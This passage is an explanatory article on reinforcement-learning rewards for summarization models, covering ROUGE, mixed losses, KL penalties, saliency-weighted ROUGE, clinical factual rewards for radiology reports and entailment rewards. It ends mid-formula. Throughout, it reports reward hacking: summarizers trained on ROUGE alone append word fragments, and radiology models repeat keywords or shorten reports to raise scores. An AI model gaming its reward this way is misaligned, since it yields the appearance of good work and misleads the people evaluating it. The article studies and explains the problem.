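# Adding entailment, saliency and question-answering rewards to ROUGE when training summarization models

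## How ROUGE is used as a reward and what it fails to see

Automatic summarization is the task of shortening a text by computer while keeping its important content. Researchers usually grade the summaries with ROUGE, a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004. ROUGE measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a *reference summary*, the human-written summary that a dataset pairs with each *source document*. In the second half of the 2010s, researchers also began to train models on ROUGE using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces an output, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well.

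Training with ROUGE as the reward raised ROUGE scores but did not always improve the summaries, and several groups added rewards for qualities that word overlap misses. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (Pasunuru and Bansal, 2018) added one reward for including the important words and another for making claims that follow from the reference summary. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) rewarded summaries from which a question-answering program could recover facts in the article. Each of these added rewards is computed by a trained model, which can make errors that ROUGE does not.

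### Summaries and datasets

Summarization systems are broadly either extractive, copying parts of the source document, or abstractive, generating new phrases that may use words not in the document. Abstractive systems can compress and rephrase as a human editor would, but they can also make claims that are not in the document.

This research often uses two news datasets. CNN/Daily Mail pairs articles from the two outlets with the bullet points shown alongside them on the outlets' websites, and has 287,113 training pairs and 11,490 test pairs. *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* (Narayan, Cohen and Lapata, 2018) introduced XSum, which pairs each of 226,711 BBC articles with a single introductory sentence, typically written by the article's author.

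A system can do well on CNN/Daily Mail by selecting and trimming sentences from the article, but on XSum it has to rewrite. About 36% of the distinct words in XSum's reference summaries do not appear in the article, compared with 17% for both CNN and Daily Mail. For two-word sequences, the share is 83% in XSum and about 54% in the other two. Copying the opening sentences of a Daily Mail article gives a ROUGE-1 score of 40.68, while copying the first sentence of an XSum article gives 16.30.

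### How ROUGE is computed

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary and its reference have in common, and ROUGE-2 counts the common pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. In each case let $m$ be the number of matches, $c$ the number of units (words or word pairs) in the generated summary, and $r$ the number in the reference. Then

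$$P=\frac{m}{c},\qquad R=\frac{m}{r},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2m}{c+r}.$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the summary that matches the reference. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference that the summary covers. Recall alone would favor long summaries and precision alone would favor short, safe ones, so most papers report the F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high. They usually multiply it by 100.

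A reader would call the summary "Two schools in Leeds closed after the storm" (eight words) equivalent to the reference "The storm closed two schools in Leeds" (seven words). But their longest common subsequence is "two schools in Leeds", so $m=4$, precision is 4/8, recall is 4/7, and ROUGE-L F1 is 8/15, or 0.53. ROUGE-1 ignores word order, and all seven reference words appear in the summary, so its F1 is 14/15, or 0.93. The sentences share four word pairs, which gives a ROUGE-2 F1 of 8/13, or 0.62.

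### From a score to a reward

The ordinary way to train a summarizer is imitation. The model sees the document and the first few words of the reference summary, and training raises the probability it assigns to the next reference word. With $x$ for the document and $y^*_t$ for the reference word at position $t$, the loss to minimize is

$$L_{ml}=-\sum_{t}\log p(y^*_t\mid y^*_1,\dots,y^*_{t-1},x).$$

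In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) gave two reasons why a low value of this loss does not guarantee good summaries. First, the model always continues from correct words during training but from its own words in use, so early mistakes accumulate. Second, a document has many acceptable summaries, but imitation favors only one of them. ROUGE is a little more tolerant of reordering, but it is a count and has no gradient for ordinary training to follow, so researchers turned to reinforcement learning.

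Most of them used self-critical training, which Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) developed in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*. For summaries, one training step works as follows.

1. The model generates a summary $y^s$ by sampling, drawing each next word at random according to its own probabilities.
2. The model generates another summary $\hat y$ greedily, taking the most probable word at every position.
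3. ROUGE scores both against the reference, giving $r(y^s)$ and $r(\hat y)$.
4. If the sample beat the greedy summary, the update raises the probability of the sample's words. If it lost, the update lowers them. The size of the push is proportional to the difference in score.

As a loss to minimize, this is

$$L_{rl}=\bigl(r(\hat y)-r(y^s)\bigr)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t\mid y^s_1,\dots,y^s_{t-1},x).$$

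If the sample scores 0.45 and the greedy summary scores 0.40, the bracket is −0.05, and the loss falls as the sample becomes more probable. If the scores are swapped, the loss instead falls as the sample becomes less probable.

The greedy score works as a baseline. ROUGE is never negative, so without the subtraction, training would raise the probability of every sampled summary and favor the good ones only through small differences in the size of the increase. Rennie and colleagues show that subtracting a number that does not depend on the sample leaves the average update unchanged and can make individual updates much less noisy. The greedy summary requires only one extra pass through the model, whereas earlier methods trained a second network to estimate the baseline.

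More recent work often uses a closely related method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples a group of outputs for the same input, subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This compares each output with the model's other sampled outputs instead of its greedy output.

The bracketed term in the formula is a single number for the whole summary, and it applies equally to every word. If a sample gets the higher score because of a good opening, the update also makes its bad ending more probable.

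### Keeping the text readable

Nothing in $L_{rl}$ refers to grammar. Paulus and colleagues noted before reporting any results that a model can game scores like ROUGE, and they proposed a mixed loss that keeps some imitation in the training:

$$L_{mixed}=\gamma L_{rl}+(1-\gamma)L_{ml}.$$

The imitation term acts as a language model, measuring how probable each human-written word is given the document and the words before it. If the model drifts toward broken sentences, it assigns less probability to well-formed reference summaries, and $L_{ml}$ rises. The weight $\gamma$ is set to 0.9984, but it also compensates for the different sizes of the two losses, so training is not as close to pure reinforcement learning as that value makes it look. The reward term is multiplied by a small factor whose sign changes from sample to sample, while the imitation term always pushes the model toward the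 reference summary.

The KL penalty, now the more common safeguard, compares the model with its own starting point. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) In the form that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the reward for output $y$ on input $x$ becomes

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

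where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\rho$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. A fluent sentence is reasonably probable under $\rho$, so producing it costs little. A string of fragments has a tiny probability under $\rho$, and once $\pi$ begins to favor it the logarithm is large and cancels the reward. The penalty also discourages the model from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the sort of text on which a learned reward is still accurate.

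Ziegler and colleagues trained a model with a positive-sentiment classifier as the reward. The further they let the model move from its starting point, the higher the reward and the less natural the text. With no constraint on this movement, the continuations became incoherent.

Both safeguards protect fluency but do little to prevent false statements, because a false sentence can be as fluent and as probable under the starting model as a true one.

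### Training on ROUGE alone

Later papers repeatedly discuss an experiment by Paulus and colleagues. They first trained a summarizer on CNN/Daily Mail by imitation, then trained two versions of it further, one with reinforcement learning on ROUGE-L alone and one with the mixed loss. For 100 test articles, they showed human raters the article, the reference summary and the generated summaries side by side, without saying which summary was which. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

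| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed loss | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and the worst ratings on both human scales. Scialom and colleagues later measured an even steeper fall in readability with a different summarizer, from 7.07 to 2.14. But the model trained on both ROUGE and imitation beat the one trained on imitation alone, both on ROUGE and with human raters, so rewarding word overlap seems to have helped when imitation kept the language readable.

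In one published example, the article is about the racing driver Jenson Button, who failed to start the Bahrain Grand Prix. The ROUGE-only summary opens with two good sentences taken almost word for word from the article, then breaks down into fragments, ending "The race. To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It still has the highest ROUGE-1 score, 50.00, against 44.00 for the mixed model's summary and 41.58 for the imitation model's. The mixed summary consists of whole sentences but still gets facts wrong. It describes Button as somebody's teammate "in the 11 races in Bahrain", but the 11 races in the article involve Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg and took place over most of a year.

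The arithmetic of F1 suggests why fragments might pay. Suppose a summary already has $m$ matches, and the model appends one more word that has probability $q$ of adding a match. The expected score goes from $2m/(c+r)$ to $2(m+q)/(c+r+1)$, which is an increase whenever

$$q>\frac{m}{c+r}=\frac{F_1}{2}.$$

At a ROUGE-L of 0.37, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has a better than 18.5% chance of extending the common subsequence. Words like "in", "and" and "the" may well meet that threshold when the reference has text left to match, even if they don't belong to a sentence. The problem varies with the ROUGE variant. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly. Pasunuru and Bansal also found that ROUGE-L worked better as a reward than ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2, and they used the mixed loss throughout.

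### A proxy under pressure

A *proxy* is a measurable score that people use in place of the quality they want. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to both ROUGE and imitation of reference summaries. *Exploiting the reward*, also known as reward hacking, means raising the score without improving the summary. The term does not imply that the model intends to do this. Training strengthens whatever scored well, including the trailing fragments.

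ROUGE was a weak proxy for human judgment even before anyone trained on it. Scialom and colleagues compared the human ratings of each summary in the three-model experiment with its ROUGE-L score. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.13 with readability and 0.18 with relevance. Some of those summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE alone, which probably lowers the correlations.

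Stiennon and colleagues found that when two summaries came from models trained by imitation, the one their human labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time. For summaries from their best model, which they had trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, the level expected by chance. They also generated increasing numbers of summaries for each post and kept the one with the highest score. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by a reward model, a network trained to predict which summary people prefer. Replacing ROUGE with a learned reward does not by itself remove the problem, though. As they trained harder against an early reward model, human preference for the summaries first rose and then fell, until the model's scores ran opposite to what people liked.

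Two experiments from 2025 give conflicting evidence on whether these problems are limited to the small models of 2017. Both used open-ended questions and instructions instead of summaries. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained two chat models with ROUGE-L as the reward, using GRPO with a KL penalty. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 before and after training. The 3-billion-parameter model fell from 3.59 to 3.37, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 3.21 to 2.62.

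In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU as the reward. BLEU is a machine translation metric related to ROUGE that measures precision and penalizes short outputs. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 the same method reached with a learned reward model. They did not train on ROUGE-L, but found that it agreed with human preferences about as well as BLEU did.

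The references may explain much of the difference. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, imitating the reference answers hurt even more than training on ROUGE, lowering the larger model's score to 2.59. The references were apparently worse than what the model could already write. In the BLEU experiment, the model had no instruction training to lose, and imitating the references raised its average score to 40.0. Chang and colleagues also report that BLEU agrees with human preferences over 72% of the time when a strong language model wrote the reference, but only 60.9% of the time when a very weak one did, which is below the 65.1% achieved by always choosing the longer response. So overlap can be a useful reward when the references are good and the model's own output is still much worse. It is not clear that both conditions hold for a summarizer trained on one set of bullet points per article.

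### Three gaps in word overlap

ROUGE would miss some errors even with better references. Each summary below is scored against the earlier reference, "The storm closed two schools in Leeds".

| Summary | ROUGE-L F1 | Compared with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A storm closed two schools in Leeds | 0.86 | Practically the same |
| The storm closed two schools in town | 0.86 | Omits which city |
| The storm closed no schools in Leeds | 0.86 | Contradicts it |
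| Severe weather shut a pair of Leeds schools | 0.13 | A fair paraphrase |

The top two rows show that ROUGE counts all words equally. Omitting "the" lowers the score by the same amount as omitting "Leeds", although a reader would miss only "Leeds". A saliency reward gives the two words different weights, based on how important a word or fact is to a good summary.

The third row scores high despite being a contradiction, because changing one word in seven reverses the meaning but removes only one match. ROUGE-1 gives it the same 0.86, and ROUGE-2 penalizes it slightly more only because the changed word is in the middle of the sentence and breaks two word pairs instead of one. The mixed loss and the KL penalty help little, since the sentence is fluent. Entailment rewards address this gap. One text entails another when the second follows from the first, and a classifier trained to recognize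 entailment should reject "no schools" given "two schools".

The paraphrase in the last row shares only "Leeds" and "schools" with the reference, and in the opposite order, so its longest common subsequence is one word long. Scialom and colleagues criticize this as an unfair penalty on good summaries. In training, it also biases the model toward the reference's wording, because a sampled paraphrase scores lower than a greedy near-copy and the update makes the paraphrase less likely. Question-answering rewards are meant to depend less on wording. A competent reader asked in which city the storm closed schools would give the same answer from the paraphrase as from the reference.

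### Two tests for an added reward

Two tests can show whether such a reward corrects ROUGE's weaknesses as a proxy for summary quality. The first is whether the summaries improved on a measure other than the one used in training. A model trained on ROUGE-L will nearly always gain on ROUGE-L, so that gain is weak evidence. A gain on a closely related score is not enough either. The 2017 model trained on ROUGE-L alone scored almost three points higher on ROUGE-1 than the model trained by imitation, but its readability was more than two and a half points lower out of ten. Human ratings are the strongest evidence, followed by automatic scores that work on a different principle from the reward.

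The other test of an added reward is what new ways it gives the summarizer to raise its score without writing a better summary. ROUGE is a simple formula, so anyone can work out on paper when an extra word will raise the score. This can't be done when the reward comes from a trained model, such as a classifier or a question-answering network. People may discover that model's flaws only after training a summarizer against it and reading the output.

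## Weighting ROUGE by the importance of words

The most direct way to make "Leeds" count for more than "the" is to weight each word in ROUGE. Pasunuru and Bansal's saliency reward, ROUGESal, is a ROUGE-L weighted this way. In radiology, where the important facts form a fairly short list, other researchers used programs that extract those facts from the text.

### Where the weights come from

The weights come from *SQuAD*, a reading-comprehension dataset. To build it, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each Wikipedia paragraph and highlight the shortest piece of text that answered each one, which produced 107,785 questions with answers. Pasunuru and Bansal treated the highlighted answers, which are 3.2 words long on average, as the important part of each sentence. They trained a tagger, a small neural network that estimates the probability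 that each word in a sentence belongs to an answer, and used that probability as the word's weight.

A phrase can answer a question without belonging in a summary. The SQuAD instructions encouraged crowdworkers to ask hard questions in their own words, but did not ask for questions about the main point of the paragraph. Names, dates and other numbers make up 52.4% of the answers, and common noun phrases another 31.8%, while verb phrases make up only 5.5%. A tagger trained on these answers will probably give high weights to people and figures and low weights to the verbs that connect them. It also works on one sentence at a time, so it can't take the rest of the article into account.

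The tagger's accuracy on held-out SQuAD data was 16.87%. This probably refers to whole answers, because most words in a sentence lie outside the answer, so a tagger that marked nothing would score much higher word by word. Some of the error is unavoidable, since a sentence containing a name, a date and a place has three reasonable answers and the crowdworkers may have asked about only one. Still, the tagger did poorly on the task it was trained for, and Pasunuru and Bansal then applied it to news.

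### The weighted score

Let $\eta(w)$ be the tagger's weight for a word, $G$ the words of the generated summary, $H$ the words of the human-written reference, and $M$ the matched words in their longest common subsequence. Then

$$P_s=\frac{\sum_{w\in M}\eta(w)}{\sum_{w\in G}\eta(w)},\qquad R_s=\frac{\sum_{w\in M}\eta(w)}{\sum_{w\in H}\eta(w)},\qquad F_s=\frac{(1+\beta^2)R_sP_s}{R_s+\beta^2P_s}.$$

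If every weight is 1, these are the ordinary ROUGE-L formulas. The constant $\beta$ sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and $\beta = 1$ gives them equal weight. For summaries of several sentences, the calculation compares each reference sentence with every generated sentence and pools the matches.

Suppose the reference is "police arrested the mayor on Tuesday" and $\beta=1$. We use invented weights of 0.8 for "mayor" and "clerk", 0.4 for "police" and "arrested", 0.3 for "Tuesday", and 0.05 for "the", "on" and "never".

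| Summary | ROUGE-L | Weighted ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| police arrested the clerk on Tuesday | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| police arrested mayor | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| police arrested mayor Tuesday | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| police never arrested the mayor on Tuesday | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Plain ROUGE-L ranks the summary with the wrong person above the short one with the right person, and the weights reverse this order. In the "clerk" summary, the matched words weigh 1.2 out of a total of 2.0 in both the summary and the reference, so precision and recall both fall to 0.60. "Police arrested mayor" leaves out only "the", "on" and "Tuesday", which together weigh 0.4.

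In the last row, the summary contradicts the reference, but its score rises from 0.92 to 0.99 because the extra word "never" now has very little weight. The weight is invented, but a real one would probably also be low, since "never" would seldom be part of the answer to a quiz question. Even if a better tagger gave "never" a weight of 0.8, the score would still be 0.83. The formula only measures how much of the weight matches, and no choice of weights can express that one word reverses the meaning of the others.

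Weighting also gives a model less incentive to end a summary with fragments such as "In. And." An extra word of any weight still raises the expected score if its chance of matching is above half the current F1, but a low-weight word changes the score very little. Omitting such words also matters less. Leaving out "the" and "on" lowers plain ROUGE-L by 0.20 but the weighted score by only 0.03. Grammar therefore depends even more on the imitation part of the mixed loss.

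### Results of training on ROUGESal

Pasunuru and Bansal took a summarizer trained by imitation on CNN/Daily Mail and trained it further on only 5,000 examples, with either plain ROUGE-L or ROUGESal as the reward.

| Measure | Imitation only | ROUGE-L reward | ROUGESal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 39.41 | 39.99 | 40.36 |
| ROUGE-L | 36.07 | 36.66 | 37.00 |
| METEOR | 18.27 | 18.93 | 19.84 |
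| Salient reference words included (tagger) | 28.00% | 28.80% | 30.86% |
| Cloze answers included | 59.36% | 60.67% | 64.66% |
| New three-word sequences | 5.58% | 6.57% | 6.00% |

The differences between the two rewards on the first five measures are statistically significant, but these measures are not equally good evidence. The tagger that picks out the salient words in the fourth row also supplied the weights during training, so a gain there mostly confirms that training worked. The same applies to the ROUGESal score, which rose from 43.05 to 46.56. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L don't use the tagger, but they count matches with the same references, and the gains are under 0.4 points. METEOR is another overlap metric, though it can also give credit for word stems and synonyms.

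The cloze result is the most independent of the reward. A cloze question is a sentence with a word or phrase removed, and CNN/Daily Mail has a set of them in which the missing items are people, places and other entities from the reference summaries. Pasunuru and Bansal checked how many of these entities each model's summaries included. This check doesn't use the tagger, and the gain of four percentage points is larger than the gain on the tagger's measure. But the entities come from the references that the reward used, and they are the kind of words that are common in SQuAD answers. The result is good evidence that the model learned to include more of the right names, but it doesn't show whether the statements about them were correct.

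The last row fits this reading. Summaries from the ROUGESal model contained fewer word sequences that were not in the article than summaries from the plain ROUGE model, and Pasunuru and Bansal suggest that the ROUGESal model was copying more names and other salient information. A small confound is that they gave imitation a weight of 0.0015 in the loss for plain ROUGE and 0.0005 for ROUGESal, so the reward was not the only difference. They also collected no human ratings of the ROUGESal model by itself, only of a model that also had an entailment reward.

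The more recent *MMLDSum-LLM* (2026), which summarizes long documents with images, takes its important words from the source document instead of using a tagger. It compares the keywords in the generated summary with key facts from the source and computes precision, recall and F1. This keyword reward has a weight of 0.5 in the total, against 0.15 for ROUGE, because missing information was the most common failure in early experiments. The rules are easier to inspect than a neural tagger, but like weighted ROUGE, they can reward a summary that says "Police never arrested the mayor" when the source says the opposite, because it contains all the right keywords.

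### Rewarding agreement on clinical findings

To catch a reversed fact, the scorer must record whether the summary asserts or denies the fact. This is difficult for news, where the possible facts are unlimited, but easier for chest X-ray reports. A radiologist's report usually has a findings section, which describes what is visible, and an impression, which summarizes the findings. In *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019) trained models to write the impression from the findings. Earlier work had found factual errors in about 30% of such machine-written summaries.

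One of their examples has the same structure as the mayor sentence. The radiologist wrote that a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) "is seen". A summary containing the phrase "no pneumothorax is observed" gets a ROUGE-L of 0.77 because the rest of it closely follows the radiologist's wording. A correct summary with different wording gets 0.44.

Their added reward uses the CheXpert labeler, a rule-based program that marks 14 observations in a report as present or absent, and that agreed closely with radiologists in an earlier evaluation (an overall F1 above 95%). They used a subset of the 14. If $v_i$ is the label for observation $i$ in the reference, $\hat v_i$ the label in the generated summary, and $m$ the number of observations, the factual accuracy is

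$$s=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[v_i=\hat v_i],$$

which is the share of labels on which the two texts agree. The full reward is $\lambda_1 r_R+\lambda_2 s$, where $r_R$ is ROUGE-L, and the loss also includes an imitation term.

Adding this reward doesn't guarantee that the true summary scores higher. Suppose the labeler tracks nine observations. The summary that denies the pneumothorax is wrong on one of them, so its $s$ is 8/9, or 0.89, while the correct one gets 1. With equal weights, the false summary still has the higher total, 1.66 against 1.44. The findings reward would need about three times the weight of ROUGE to reverse the order. The score also penalizes omissions only lightly, because most diseases are absent from most reports. If two of nine diseases are present, a summary that mentions neither still agrees with the reference on the other seven.

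Zhang and colleagues knew about the second problem and used a stricter measure for evaluation. Their factual F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each observation over the whole test set, so a model that never reports a rare disease gets no credit for that disease. They tested on reports from Stanford University Hospital and Rhode Island Hospital.

| Training | ROUGE-L, Stanford | Factual F1, Stanford | ROUGE-L, Rhode Island | Factual F1, Rhode Island |
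|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 46.6 | 55.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 49.5 | 63.2 | 55.7 | 73.3 |
| Findings reward | 48.0 | 65.9 | 52.9 | 75.4 |
| Both rewards | 49.3 | 64.5 | 54.7 | 74.8 |

Most of the improvement came from ROUGE. At Stanford, training on ROUGE-L raised factual F1 by 7.3 points, and adding the findings reward raised it by another 1.3. The extra gain is weak evidence because the same labeler supplies both the findings reward and the factual F1. Training on ROUGE alone did not use that labeler. Its gain may come partly from reducing the imitation model's use of stock phrases, which ROUGE also discourages because they overlap little with a reference that describes an actual finding. On the Stanford development set, 34% of the imitation model's summaries contained "no significant interval change", compared with 17% of the radiologists' own. With both rewards,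 the share fell to 24%.

Two radiologists compared summaries of 50 reports without knowing their source. They rated the model with both rewards as more correct than the imitation model in 31% of comparisons and less correct in 14%, with the rest tied. They preferred the imitation model for fluency, 33% to 7%, but the model with both rewards overall, 48% to 28%. These ratings are independent of the labeler and are evidence of better summaries. They do not show which reward was responsible, because the radiologists didn't see summaries from the model trained on ROUGE alone.

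The approach also needs a short list of facts that matter. This kind of labeler misses errors that don't change whether a disease is reported as present, such as a wrong adjective. Zhang and colleagues left open how to extend the approach to general summarization.

### Clinical rewards in 2025 and 2026

Recent radiology systems mostly generate reports directly from X-ray images, with no source text to summarize. The rewards still compare the output with a radiologist's report, but they use newer scorers, and most of the training uses GRPO. CheXbert, a neural successor to the CheXpert labeler, detects the same 14 observations. RadGraph extracts entities, such as diagnoses and body parts, and the relations between them, and RadGraph F1 measures how many of these a report shares with its reference. According to the review *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*,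 RadGraph F1 tracked radiologists' judgments better than any other single metric, and only RadCliQ, a composite of RadGraph F1, CheXbert similarity and two text-similarity scores, did better.

RadGraph F1 has done much worse as a reward than as a metric. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on several rewards, including GLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. They also scored the reports with GREEN, a language model that checks for clinically significant errors and was not used in any of the rewards.

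| Reward | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 26.0 | 49.0 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadGraph F1 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 20.1 | 23.5 | 93 |
| RadCliQ | 29.9 | 57.0 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| GLEU | 29.8 | 56.0 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered every other score in the table. A likely reason is that leaving out doubtful statements protects precision. This training also didn't produce the best RadGraph F1, although the reward was a stricter variant than the score in the table. GLEU, which uses no medical knowledge, did almost as well as RadCliQ. Its lead on GREEN may be partly due to length, since GREEN tends to give longer reports higher scores.

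Guo, Tahir and Wang (2026), in *REVA-PO*, also ended up rewarding word overlap, in their case BLEU-4. They show that a report can score well on RadGraph F1 by repeating keywords. One beginning "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no effusion effusion no" gets 0.75, while a sensible paraphrase of the reference gets 0.50. BLEU gives them 0.03 and 0.17. Their trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this weakness badly, since CheXpert F1 still rose slightly, from 0.474 to 0.480, with RadGraph F1 as the reward. With BLEU-4 it rose to 0.506.

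In three studies, rewarding overlap improved clinical accuracy scores as much, or nearly as much, as rewarding clinical content. Radiology may be an unusually favorable case because radiologists describe the same findings in much the same words, so matching the wording often means matching the facts. To measure this, Guo and colleagues sampled four reports per image and checked whether each scored above or below the group average on BLEU-4 and on CheXpert F1. The two metrics agreed 75.6% of the time before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterward. A news summary has many more acceptable wordings, so agreement there would probably be lower.

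The evidence on disease labels as a reward is mixed. Guo and colleagues report that training on CheXpert F1 collapsed early every time, which they attribute to the wide spread of its scores among reports for the same image. But *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained successfully on CheXbert F1, even though it selected images for which the labels varied most between samples. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so a wide spread does not by itself make the updates larger, and something else in Guo and colleagues' setup may have caused the collapse.

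Lu and colleagues also brought back word weights, but in a different place from ROUGESal. ROUGESal uses its weights to compute the score, while Lu and colleagues leave the score alone and weight the update:

$$A_i^t=A_i\,w_i^t,$$

where $A_i$ is how far report $i$ beat or fell short of its group, and $w_i^t$ is the weight of its $t$-th word. One version gives more weight to words that are common in one sampled report and rare in the others. Another gives more weight to words that strongly affect CheXbert's prediction of the diseases in the reference. A word like "effusion" then gets a bigger push than "there is". The risk is that if a report beats its group despite one invented finding, the distinctive words of that finding get a bigger push too. The method reached an F1 of 0.516 on MIMIC-CXR, the largest public chest X-ray dataset for this task, with 20% of the reinforcement learning data.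 CheXbert F1 is also the main part of the reward, so this result has the same weakness as the factual F1 of 2019.

Clinical scores can also move in opposite directions. *SDR* (2026) tested rewards based on the distance between two sets. With one of these rewards, a small model's CheXbert F1 on impressions, which is based on disease labels, rose from 0.755 to 0.778, while its RadGraph F1 fell from 0.224 to 0.160.

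Several groups now combine scorers. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026) uses five, ranging from BLEU to a language-model judge, and its model leads the ReXrank leaderboard. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) rewards both disease labels and RadGraph matches, and gives rare observations extra weight so that the model can't do well on common ones alone. *DobicVLM* (2026) bases 30% of its total reward on a simpler measure, the share of a fixed list of anatomical terms that appears in the report, so a report can earn the full 30% by naming every term, regardless of what it says about them.

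None of these content scores measures whether a statement refers to the right part of the image. *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a factual reward with and without a second reward for locating the right region. The factual reward alone gave worse results on most metrics than using neither reward, apparently because the model could get this reward for a correct description attached to the wrong region.

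## Entailment rewards that compare the summary with the human-written one

An entailment classifier takes any two texts and estimates whether the second follows from the first. It doesn't require the list of possible findings that the labeler for chest X-ray reports needed to detect reversed facts, so it can also score news summaries. Pasunuru and Bansal used an entailment classifier for their second added reward, which they called Entail.

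### Entailment classification

The classifier takes a premise followed by a hypothesis and divides its probability among three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. If the premise is "The storm closed two schools in Leeds", then "Two schools closed" is an entailment because it follows from the premise. "The storm closed no schools in Leeds" is a contradiction because it can't be true if the premise is, and "Winds reached 90 miles an hour" is neutral because the premise doesn't settle whether it is true. The order of the texts matters, since "Two schools closed" does not entail the original premise, which also mentions the storm and Leeds.

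Most classifiers of this period learned from two datasets. For one of them, SNLI, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers the caption of a photo without the photo. The workers wrote one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption. This produced 570,152 pairs of captions.

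Captions describe simple visible scenes, so *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, another 433,000 pairs collected in much the same way from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. MultiNLI's premises average 22.3 words, compared with 14.1 in SNLI, but premises in both datasets are far shorter than a news article.

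Pasunuru and Bansal trained a classifier on both datasets, using the design from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016). The classifier matches the words of one text with related words in the other, compares the matched words, and adds up the comparisons to choose a label. The basic version ignores word order, but an optional step takes a little of it into account.

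### An earlier version for video captions

Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, first used entailment to correct CIDEr, a score for the word sequences that a caption shares with several human-written captions. Let $e$ be the highest probability that any of the human captions entails the generated one. The corrected reward is

$$\text{CIDEnt}=\begin{cases}\text{CIDEr}-\lambda & \text{if } e<\beta,\\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

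They set $\beta$ to 0.33 and $\lambda$ to roughly the average CIDEr of the model trained by imitation. During training, the model produced the caption "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool" for a video of a man and a woman. The caption's CIDEr was 192.5, but its entailment probability was 0.02, so it received the penalty.

The penalty may have been too small for a case like this. On the same scale, $\lambda$ was 45 for one dataset and 75 for the other. Even after the larger deduction, the whale caption scores 117.5, which is above the imitation model's average of 83.9 on that dataset. Training could therefore still have made the whale caption more likely, although a correct caption would have scored higher.

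Adding the entailment penalty to CIDEr helped overall. In 250 comparisons on MSR-VTT, the larger dataset, human raters found the CIDEnt model's captions more relevant in 18.4% of cases and the CIDEr model's in 11.6%, and saw no difference in the remaining 70%. The two models were equal on coherence. With BLEU as the reward, raters judged the captions worse than those of the imitation model, with or without the entailment penalty.

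Entailment rewards are well suited to captions. The classifier was 92% accurate on them, since SNLI consists of captions. Each MSR-VTT video also has 20 human captions, and a generated caption is not penalized if it follows from any one of them, whereas a CNN/Daily Mail article has only one reference summary.

### The Entail reward

For summaries, Pasunuru and Bansal made entailment a separate reward, which removed the need to tune a penalty. If $G$ is the reference summary, $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the sentences of the generated summary $S$, and $e(G,s_i)$ is the probability that the reference entails sentence $i$, then

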